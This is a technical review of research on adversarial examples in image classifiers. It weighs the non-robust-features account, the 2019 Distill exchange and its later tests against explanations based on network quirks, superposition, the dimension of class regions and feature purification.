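$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\mu,\Sigma),\qquad \hat y=\mathrm{sign}\left(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\right)$$

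The second formula is the classifier that ordinary training finds. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures differences relative to the data's spread. A difference of 0.2 is large in a direction where points typically vary by 0.05, but small where they vary by 1. An l2 budget treats all directions alike, and in this model, vulnerability comes from the mismatch between these two ways of measuring distance.

Suppose the first feature averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The averages are 2 standard deviations from the midpoint for the first feature and 4 for the second, so the second predicts the class better. The classifier gives them weights of 2 and 80 and is right more than 99.99% of the time. But an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.3 can move the second feature's average from +0.2 to −0.1, which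 reduces accuracy to about 19%.

Adversarial training learns the same centres but replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which describes an equal spread in all directions. The term 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. Ilyas and colleagues derive this formula for a slightly relaxed attack, which limits the average size of the changes. At a budget of 0.3, λ is about 10 in this example. The formula then raises the standard deviation of the second, fragile feature from 0.05 to 0.34, but that of the first only from 1 to 1.09. The classifier therefore treats the fragile feature as much noisier than it is and gives both features a weight of about 1.7. Clean accuracy drops to 98.6%, while accuracy under attack rises from 19% to 96%.

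They also calculated how much an attack raises the loss of the ordinary classifier. In this version, the attacker has no fixed budget but pays a price C for larger changes. If the spread of the data has variances v₁ to v_d along its d main directions, the increase is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C v_i}{C v_i-1}\right)^2-d$$

where C is large enough to make every denominator positive. With C = 2 and variances of 1 and 1, this is 6. With variances of 1.4 and 0.6, which have the same total, it is about 36, almost all of it from the narrower direction. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions, because the data's measure of distance then agrees with the attacker's.

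The model may also explain Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust networks change what people see. In the two-feature example, the most effective attack on the ordinary classifier is at 83° to the line between the class centres, so it barely moves a point towards the other class. For the robust classifier the angle is 40°, so the attack makes the point look more like a typical member of the other class. Ilyas and colleagues prove an improvement of this kind only for the least favourable placement of the centres.

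Photographs are much more complicated than two Gaussian clouds, so results from the Gaussian model may not hold for them. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that in a simple Gaussian task, a classifier can reach perfect clean accuracy even after an attacker has altered the training data so strongly that almost all of it is effectively mislabelled, but this does not carry over to CIFAR-10. The Gaussian model explains how useful features can be fragile, while the evidence that photographs contain such features comes from the experiments with altered image training sets.

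### Medical images

Useful non-robust features also occur in medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of small images from the MedMNIST collection, including tissue slides, X-rays and ultrasound. They used a WideResNet and an l-infinity budget of 4/255, and measured balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally regardless of how many images it has.

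Networks trained only on the altered images scored well above chance on all five sets of ordinary test images. They reached 59.24% on PathMNIST (tissue slides), where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), where guessing would give 50%. These networks scored 0% under AutoAttack, as one would expect if they relied on fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues reported accuracy only on ordinary images for their equivalent networks.

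Adversarially trained networks scored between 57% and 74% under AutoAttack but lost accuracy on clean images. On PathMNIST, clean accuracy fell from 88.55% with ordinary training to 76.08%, and on OctMNIST (retinal scans) it fell from 82.90% to 72.60%. On PneumoniaMNIST, the robust network's clean accuracy was 83.68%, only 2 points above that of the network trained on the altered images. So a network that uses patterns a radiologist would not notice can classify these X-rays almost as well as one that uses patterns that survive an attack.

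When the images were artificially corrupted, for example with blur, noise or changes in contrast, the order reversed on four of the five sets and the adversarially trained network scored higher. On corrupted OctMNIST images, it scored 60.90% and the ordinary network 27.72%. Mouton and colleagues had not trained either network on such corruptions, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. They also did not test images from other hospitals or scanners.

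When the budget was doubled to 8/255, the scores changed somewhat, but networks trained on the altered images still performed well above chance. All the networks were convolutional and used images only 32 pixels wide, so the results may differ for transformers or full-sized scans. Mouton and colleagues also used only random targets. Some of the 59% on PathMNIST could therefore come from robust features that the attack changed slightly, and measuring how much would require a version with shifted targets.

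## Data experiments: evidence that non-robust features are not the whole cause

The experiments with altered training sets show that ordinary attacks can exploit patterns that help classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues went further in the abstract of their 2019 paper, writing that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to the presence of non-robust features", but later experiments have found exceptions.

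The ceiling on robust accuracy depends partly on how common the exceptions are. Better training might remove a quirk of one network without lowering its accuracy, but if an attack exploits a pattern that helps with ordinary photographs, the network has to stop using that pattern to resist the attack.

### The 2019 exchange in Distill

In August 2019 *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, published six comments from researchers it had invited to test the paper's claims, with replies from the original team. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) note in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first. Both rebuilt the main experiment and got the same kind of result. No commenter reported a failed replication, and the dispute was about what the result meant.

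Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made the most direct challenge, with the non-transferring attack. It fools one network f but leaves ten others, which differ from f only in their random starting weights, on the correct label y. With t as the target class, the attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as plain PGD (99.6%). But only 0.8% of attempts also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment, a network trained on the PGD images classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly. A network trained on the non-transferring images classified only 2.5% correctly, worse than guessing, because it had matched visible shapes to the wrong labels.

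Engstrom and colleagues, the six researchers who wrote the original paper, replied that they had meant that useful features cause some adversarial examples, not all, and that fixing flaws in networks therefore won't solve the whole problem. They also saw the new result as support for their account of why attacks transfer.

The reply's claim that networks trained on the original shifted set relied more on the faint patterns than on visible shapes is less secure. In Nakkiran's replication with l2 attacks, this held by a small margin. Accuracy was 33.2% on the true labels, which reflects use of the faint patterns, and 27.3% on the shifted labels, which reflects use of visible shapes. With l-infinity attacks, the order reversed, with 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. Networks learned from the faint patterns in both cases, but which cue they relied on more depended on the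 attack.

Nakkiran also constructed a task whose data contain no fragile pattern. Every image is almost entirely black or white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per value. But after a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one epoch and lost its robustness as it memorised the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this example too, and noted that networks stay robust on this task without label noise or overfitting. CIFAR-10 has much cleaner labels, so memorising wrong labels probably explains less of the fragility there.

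Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked whether the altered images still carry traces of robust features. Goh trained a new linear classifier on only ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. It scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random-target set, and 6.8% after training on the shifted set. Guessing would score 10%, so robust features could explain part of the accuracy from the random-target set, but there is no sign that they helped with the shifted set. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%, so robust features may account for a larger share of the accuracy than Goh's comparison implies. Engstrom and colleagues called the concern valid and said it was one of their reasons for building the shifted set.

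Two comments criticize the definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart. The counterpart can give the same score for every natural image but a different score for altered images that never occur naturally, so it is equally useful but not robust.

In a second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh looked for real examples among linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values with weights a. An attack with budget ε reduces the usefulness of such a feature to

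$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

For l2 attacks, the numerator of the fraction is the length of a, and the denominator measures how much the weighted sum varies across the data. A feature is therefore fragile if photographs hardly vary along it. Goh examined the main directions in which CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs vary. Fine-grained patterns were more fragile and less useful than coarse ones, and no single direction seemed to be both useful and fragile. Goh could build a feature that was both in only two ways. One was to add up many weak, fragile patterns, as in the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues. The other was to mix a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one, which is the loophole that the shifted set closes. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows this mixture and agreed that the field needs a better definition.

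Wallace tested whether a network could learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. He used a ResNet-18 trained for two epochs to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these mislabelled images classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. Wallace also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothes as digits, and a network trained on those pictures classified 91% of MNIST digits correctly. He concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them.

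Engstrom and colleagues replied that this leak consists of useful features. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because the picture is green, and green backgrounds do help to identify frogs in real photographs. The group also cited Nakkiran's non-transferring images, which are labeled with one network's wrong answers too. A new network learns nothing useful from those images, so wrong answers alone are not enough to teach a network useful features.

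Other commenters treated the feature account as a special case of a wider principle, that networks rely on superficial correlations and fail when those correlations change, whether or not an attacker causes the change. Their evidence included networks that classify images from fine detail alone. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that research should cover more than small pixel changes. But they noted that most researchers had seen sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would not have, and had not attributed it to useful features.

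### Patterns that help with only one training objective

A pattern can help a network predict labels even if it contains little information about what a picture shows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark added to the training images of one class so that a network associates the mark with that class. They propose that a real feature should be useful under several training objectives.

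Li and colleagues tested this with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion training, it removes noise. They trained networks on natural images, on images rebuilt from a robust network, and on images altered to contain only an ordinary network's non-robust features. They then trained one linear layer on top of each network to predict the labels. The table gives test accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images, as a fraction of the accuracy the same method reached with natural images.

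| Training objective | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10 the difference was smaller, for example 0.791 and 0.433 under contrastive learning. Attacks followed a similar pattern, transferring well between three architectures trained on labels but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when the architecture was the same.

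Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one objective. But the comparison with a backdoor is flawed, because these faint patterns occur in ordinary test photographs and a backdoor mark doesn't.

The low scores also have a simpler explanation. To fill in a missing patch of an altered dog picture, a network mainly has to learn what dogs look like, and the task doesn't reward learning a faint pattern typical of cats. Contrastive learning also crops and recolours its images heavily, which may destroy such patterns. The experiment therefore shows that these methods don't learn the patterns, but it doesn't show that the patterns don't help predict the label.

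The definition of Ilyas and colleagues refers only to labels, so it includes features that are useful under only one training objective. But with such features, a network's vulnerability depends on its objective as well as on the data. A different objective might make the network ignore those patterns, but would not make it robust, because other objectives have fragile patterns of their own. Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network and trained new networks on them. These reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with contrastive learning but only 18.7% with label prediction. Li and colleagues suggest adversarial training with several objectives at once, but did not test it.

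The attack method also caused some of the poor transfer. An attack using the full contrastive loss lowered a network's classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack that only pushed the network's internal representation of the image away from the original lowered it to 33.2%.

### Adversarial bugs

Nakkiran built exceptions on purpose, so we cannot tell from them how often ordinary attacks produce such exceptions. In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues set out to measure this. They call an adversarial example an "adversarial bug" if it fools the classifier without adding or removing a pattern that predicts the label in the data.

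For each network under attack, they trained four more with the same design and training method but different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' outputs, written f̃, and compared the average for the original image x with the average for the attacked image x′:

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are and is 0 when they are identical. The denominator ρ is the average distance between the outputs for clean images of the original class y and those for clean images of the attack's class t. Suppose the outputs for clean cats and clean dogs are 0.8 apart on average. If an attack that makes one network answer "dog" for a cat changes the other networks' average output by 0.04, the score is 0.05, which suggests a bug. If it changes the output by 0.8,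 the score is 1, which means the attack changes the other networks' output as much as replacing the cat with a real dog would on average.

The measure assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn the same patterns from the data but have different quirks. To check this, Crawford and colleagues took images attacked with a budget of 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. A real pattern should survive these changes. Images from a standard PGD attack kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while images made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the true label 85.7% of the time.

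This is good evidence that the two kinds of image differ, but it may exaggerate how unstable naturally occurring bugs are. Nakkiran's attack rewards images that other networks classify correctly, so it may strengthen the features of the true class and make the images more likely to return to that class.

The next table shows how the mix changes on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that score below 0.10, a rough estimate of the share that are bugs.

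| Training | Budget | Robust accuracy (%) | Score below 0.10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8 | 42.8 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary, on a robust dataset | 3/255 | 42.2 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary, on a robust dataset | 5/255 | 9.3 | 30.9 |
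| Ordinary, on a robust dataset | 8/255 | 2.0 | 9.6 |

In the ordinary network, apparent bugs make up most successful attacks at the smallest budget and almost none at 8/255. In the adversarially trained network, they become rare only at 32/255. Crawford and colleagues also estimated that the smallest change that alters the shared patterns enough to fool a network averages about 3/255 for the ordinary network and 13/255 for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore made these patterns about four times as hard to manipulate.

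At the leaderboard's budget of 8/255, more than a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network look like bugs. These attacks lowered the network's accuracy from 87.8% to 61.6%, so bugs would account for roughly 10 of the 26 points lost. A network without these bugs might recover some of those points without giving up any useful pattern. The share of bugs varies between datasets and was only 9.4% on SVHN.

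The scores at small budgets probably overstate the number of bugs. If an image is close to the boundary between cat and dog, a slight change in a shared pattern is enough to flip the label. The other networks' outputs then also change only slightly, which gives a low score even though no quirk is involved. The scores could also understate the number of bugs, because all five networks have the same design, and a weakness caused by that design would count as a pattern in the data. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds of attack.

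### The weakness of robust datasets

Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained in the ordinary way on a robust dataset had 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. If robust features were enough, the two networks should be nearly equally robust.

Li and colleagues take this kind of gap as evidence that the data are not the only source of vulnerability. In their AutoAttack tests, label-trained networks had about 19% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. At an l-infinity budget of 4/255, label-trained networks had about 12% robust accuracy, while networks trained with contrastive learning on a robust dataset had only 0.2%. Training details also mattered, as random flips, crops and colour changes raised robust accuracy at the l2 budget from 8.2% to 20.8% on the same robust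 dataset.

*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) found similar evidence in kernel models, which approximate extremely wide neural networks. It split a model's predictions into separate features and kept only the most robust ones. The resulting models had some robustness on a two-class task, but on MNIST's ten digits they could not reach useful accuracy without losing robustness.

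Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, offer a different explanation, gradient masking. They optimised training images so that a model trained on them would resist attacks. With 5,000 such MNIST images, a kernel model reached 76.6% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3. But models trained on the optimised images had almost no usable gradient, and attacks that did not depend on gradients worked much better. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained on the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues.

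Masking can explain why some early measurements were too high, but not the gap at 8/255, where PGD had already lowered accuracy to 2.0%. In Li and colleagues' test at 4/255, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy only from 14.4% to 12.4%.

Crawford and colleagues concluded that robust datasets still contain non-robust features, not that networks trained on them simply lack protection against bugs. In their view, networks build robust features partly from non-robust ones, so ordinary training on the rebuilt images can pick up the non-robust ones again. At 8/255, more than 90% of successful attacks on a network trained this way also noticeably changed the other networks' outputs, which fits this explanation.

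They also used the network trained on the robust dataset to rebuild the images a second time. If the network had learned robust features, the new images should have resembled the classes in their new labels. Instead, they mostly resembled the images the search started from, as they do when an ordinary network guides the search. This comparison relies on looking at sample images.

The same measurements allow a rough test of the explanation at smaller budgets. At 3/255, attacks lowered the accuracy of the network trained on the robust dataset by 42 points, from 84.5% to 42.2%. About 40% of the successful attacks looked like bugs, which is about 17 points of the drop. The adversarially trained network lost fewer than 5 points in total at this budget, so bugs would account for at least 12 points of the 41-point gap between the two networks. At 5/255, the same calculation gives about 19 of nearly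 70 points.

At 8/255, bugs seem to contribute nothing to the gap, but this is partly because of how the attack works. PGD can keep changing an image after the label has flipped, so with a large budget it may start by exploiting a bug and end by altering a shared pattern. A bug that was enough to fool the network at 3/255 still exists at 8/255. The re-emergence of non-robust features therefore probably explains most of the gap, but weaker protection against bugs may also contribute.

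### Patterns that mislead without an attack

A pattern that predicts the label on average can still point to the wrong class in a particular photograph. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind TRADES) looked for such cases among 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs in *Natural Jammers* (October 2026). They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Both classified 33,071 images correctly and both got 9,787 wrong. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002, and only the robust network on 2,140. The robust network therefore lost 10 points of clean accuracy on some images and gained 4.3 on others, a net loss of 5.7 points.

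They argue that fine detail misled the ordinary network on the 2,140 images. Filtering out the finest detail corrected its answer on 31.8% of them and caused errors on only 15% of the images both networks classified correctly. When they transplanted the fine detail onto other photographs, the wrong answer carried over in just 0.17% of cases. The detail therefore seems to mislead only in combination with the rest of the picture.

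The selection of images weakens this evidence. The ordinary network had misclassified all 2,140, so any change to the images could only raise its accuracy from zero. Cropping 2% of the image removed 738 images from the group and added 873 new ones, which could also happen if most of the affected images lie close to a boundary between classes. Two ordinary networks would disagree on some images too, and without that comparison it is unclear how many of the 2,140 involve non-robust features. Which images were affected also depended heavily on the network, and different designs typically shared less than 15% of them.

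The feature claim only requires a pattern to be useful on average, so it is compatible with patterns that mislead the network on some images. But these patterns do suggest that when a network stops using them, it gains some accuracy on clean images as well as losing some.

### How much of the feature claim stands

Crawford and colleagues have since run a fairly direct test of Engstrom and colleagues' narrower claim, that repairing quirks in networks won't remove adversarial vulnerability. They trained a network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which, like adversarial weight perturbation, favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At a perturbation size of 1/255, the share of attacks that looked like bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, but at 8/255 it was still below 1%. The change needed to alter the shared patterns was no larger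 than for an ordinary network.

This evidence supports the narrower claim that photographs contain useful but fragile patterns, and that these are enough to leave an ordinary network defenceless at the usual budget even after most of its apparent bugs are gone. The 2019 abstract was worded too strongly, because some attacks work without such patterns, and because the training objective and other choices affect robustness on the same images. The balance between bugs and fragile patterns is less certain for adversarially trained networks. Crawford and colleagues' example had 61.6% robust accuracy under PGD, well below the leaderboard's best, and the share of bugs among the remaining errors of the 73.71% network is unknown.

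## Studies of the network's representations as the cause

The data can't be the whole cause of adversarial examples, so several teams have looked for the rest of the cause in the network's representation, the numbers it computes internally to describe an image. For each account, one question is whether the network adds a weakness of its own or only passes on the fragile patterns in the data.

### Superposition

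Researchers often treat a feature such as "fur" or "wheel" as a direction in the space of a layer's numbers. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means storing more features than that, in directions that partly overlap. It works as long as features are sparse, meaning that each image contains only a few of them.

Suppose a layer stores 100 features as directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions. However it arranges them, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap between two features is at least 0.2. A photograph that fully contains one other feature therefore shifts the layer's reading for "cat" by about 0.2, although there is no cat in it. The network can suppress such errors, known as interference, by ignoring any reading below a threshold, say 0.5. Now an attacker changes each of the other 99 features by only 0.05, up or down depending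 on the sign of its overlap with "cat". If every overlap is 0.2 in size, the reading rises by

$$99\times0.05\times0.2\approx0.99$$

which is almost as much as a real cat would add. With random signs, the typical shift would be only 0.1. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, but it applies to features inside the network instead of pixels.

The idea that superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which found that the vulnerability of small artificial networks more than tripled as superposition formed. The paper also acknowledges compelling explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also uses toy models to study the link.

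Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, made the most direct case for it. They trained 30 toy networks to compress a list x of 100 features into 20 numbers h and then rebuild the list:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

W is a table of learned weights, b holds the thresholds, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each stored feature adds about 1 to the sum of the squared weights, so dividing that sum by 20 gives the number of features per dimension. Toy networks store more features when each one occurs less often, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. They then attacked the inputs with changes of up to 10% of the average input's l2 length and measured how much worse the rebuilt lists became.

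Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. When half of the training examples were adversarial, the networks stored fewer features per dimension from equally sparse data. Gorton and Lewis compared one pair of networks in detail, and the robust one had about half as much interference between features. Robust networks were often less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

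Making features rarer also changes the data, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should work against their result, because an attack has fewer routes through the network when fewer features are active. The toy networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them. Since there are no labels, no pattern can be both predictive and fragile, yet the networks are still vulnerable. Superposition can therefore make a network vulnerable without non-robust features, at least in a toy model.

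### Looking for superposition in a real network

Nobody has a list of the true features of a network trained on photographs, so Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original numbers from that list. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature. If a layer contains many overlapping features, a list with only 16 non-zero entries should rebuild those numbers poorly.

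Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ImageNet ResNet-18 networks, one trained normally and the others adversarially with l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Whether the autoencoders were allowed 8, 16 or 32 non-zero entries, they consistently reconstructed the more robust networks' activations better, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks activate many interfering features at once, but FGSM raised it only to 128.

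Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network and see whether robustness followed. Their ResNet-18 experiment therefore shows a change that comes with adversarial training, but it doesn't show that superposition made the ordinary network fragile. It also measured superposition only indirectly, through the error in rebuilding the network's internal numbers. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the lower error after adversarial training, but a robust network might discard fine detail, and its internal numbers might then vary in fewer ways and be easier to rebuild.

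A second team got a more complicated result. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but they estimated how many features a layer effectively uses:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here p_i is feature i's share of the total activity in the sparse autoencoder's list. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one accounts for 70% of the activity and the other three for 10% each, F is about 2.6. The degree of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

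The effect of adversarial training on superposition depended on the task and the size of the network. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce it. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features when there were two classes, and cut it by up to 60% when there were ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers.

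Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can add features for defence, while one without it has to drop some. That could also explain the ImageNet result, since a ResNet-18 is a small network for 1,000 classes. But the two teams measured different things. A layer could use more features and still have less harmful interference if the added features overlapped in ways an attacker can't exploit. Feature counts also vary with the settings of the sparse autoencoder, so Bereska and colleagues advise using them only for comparisons. Their results do rule out the simple version of the hypothesis, in which a network becomes more robust only by storing fewer features.

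### Could interference explain the mislabelled dogs?

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition also explains why, in experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, networks trained on attacked images of dogs labelled "cat" learned to recognise real cats. In their view, the attack works through interfering combinations of useful features, so training on those combinations teaches the new network something useful.

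If so, the argument for non-robust features has a gap. Ilyas and colleagues inferred that the attack adds something to the dog picture that real cats also have. But the new network might have one internal "cat" feature that responds to real cats because of their shape and to the attacked dogs because of interference. The network could then learn to connect this feature with the label "cat" even though the two kinds of picture share no pattern.

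This requires features to interfere in much the same way in the new network as in the network under attack, although the two start from different random weights. *Toy Models of Superposition* offers a possible reason. The arrangement of features may depend heavily on which of them tend to occur together in the data. So even if interference causes the vulnerability, the photographs may largely determine which features interfere, and the superposition account is then less of a rival to the data account than its title suggests.

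### How much of image space a class takes up

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at all the images that a network would call a cat, including ones that no camera would take. For each class c they define a region that contains every possible image to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 for that class:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^{D}:\;p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

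D is the number of values in an image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample the region, they start from an image of random noise, change it step by step to raise the probability of the class, and stop once it passes 0.9. They then measure how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio:

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The λ values are the variances of the samples along their main directions. Samples that vary equally in three directions have a participation ratio of 3. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is only 1.4, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

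| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio of class region | Participation ratio of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions with lower participation ratios, although none had been trained to lower this ratio. Salvatore and colleagues found the same trend on ImageNet. They argue that a region extending in nearly every direction must pass close to nearly every image, so a picture of a dog is always close to an input that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

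They illustrate this with a region shaped like an ellipsoid that has d dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to it is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\;\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\right\}^2$$

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. For a 10-dimensional ellipsoid the first term is about 510. With the radii that Salvatore and colleagues chose, the total falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. Two random images are 512 apart on the same scale.

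But the region has to be large as well as high-dimensional to be close. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions and an effective radius of 1 would still be at a squared distance of about 468. Even a squared distance of 50 is far outside the leaderboard's budget, since changing every value by 8/255 gives only about 3. The formula illustrates a trend but doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

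### Is dimension a cause or another measure of robustness?

The evidence from the 18 networks is a correlation, and the sampling method may produce part of it. Each sample is a noise image plus the change needed to reach 90% confidence. For an ordinary network that change is tiny, so the sample is still almost pure noise, which varies about equally in all 3,072 directions. The participation ratio therefore depends partly on how much an image must change to fool the network, which is close to what robust accuracy measures. If the search started from photographs, the same ordinary network would probably have a much lower participation ratio.

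Salvatore and colleagues measured the distances from photographs as well as from noise. The distances from photographs were slightly shorter, but across networks they correlated closely with the distances from noise. This supports using noise to compare networks' distances, but it doesn't show what the participation ratio measures.

The 0.9 threshold is also much stricter for robust networks, which typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70% on test images they get right, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. For robust networks, it therefore excludes many normal photographs of the class. Multiplying all of a network's raw class scores by a constant greater than 1 would enlarge its regions without changing any of its answers, so its robust accuracy would stay the same.

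The comparison with about 10 dimensions for natural photographs is also uneven. People recognise a cat in a drawing, in odd colours or through heavy noise, so the images a person would call a cat are a much larger set than cat photographs, but Salvatore and colleagues measured only the photographs. As a rough guide, adding independent noise as strong as the variation between photographs would raise a participation ratio of 10 to about 40. That is still well below 250, so the gap between networks and people is probably real, but its size is unknown.

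Ordinary networks assign classes with high confidence to images that look like static. Samples from most robust networks look like noise too. But some samples from a network with 71.07% robust accuracy were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer, and the participation ratios of those classes were between 80 and 140. This fits the experiments in which attacks on robust networks changed what people saw. However, the main directions of variation in the robust networks' regions matched those of photographs little better than chance, so a lower dimension alone does not make a network represent images as people do.

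Ignoring some fragile features might explain why a robust network's whole region shrinks, although Salvatore and colleagues argue against the data account that it would not. A network that responds to faint patterns will classify almost any image, even static, as a cat once someone adds the right pattern, so its "cat" region extends in almost every direction. A network that ignores those patterns requires visible structure, which far fewer images have. Large class regions may therefore reflect reliance on non-robust features, measured across all of image space.

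### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, have a proof of what adversarial training removes, though only for a small network and artificial data. In their model an image is

$$x=Mz+\xi$$

M is a dictionary of d orthogonal patterns, z lists how strongly each pattern is present, and ξ is noise. Only about k patterns are present in any one image, where k is smaller than the square root of d. The label is the sign of the sum of z's entries weighted by w*.

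The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. After ordinary training, the weights of many of these neurons are approximately

$$w_i\approx M_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'}$$

leaving out constants. The neuron has learned one pattern M_j, which is robust, plus a trace of every other pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li call these traces a dense mixture.

If d = 10,000 and k = 27, each trace has a weight of about 0.0027. A normal image of length 1 contains only about 27 patterns, so the mixture adds about 0.003 to the neuron's input. A perturbation of the same length that contains a little of all 10,000 patterns, each with the right sign, adds 0.27, about 100 times as much. A perturbation a tenth as long still adds about ten times as much through the mixture as the whole image does.

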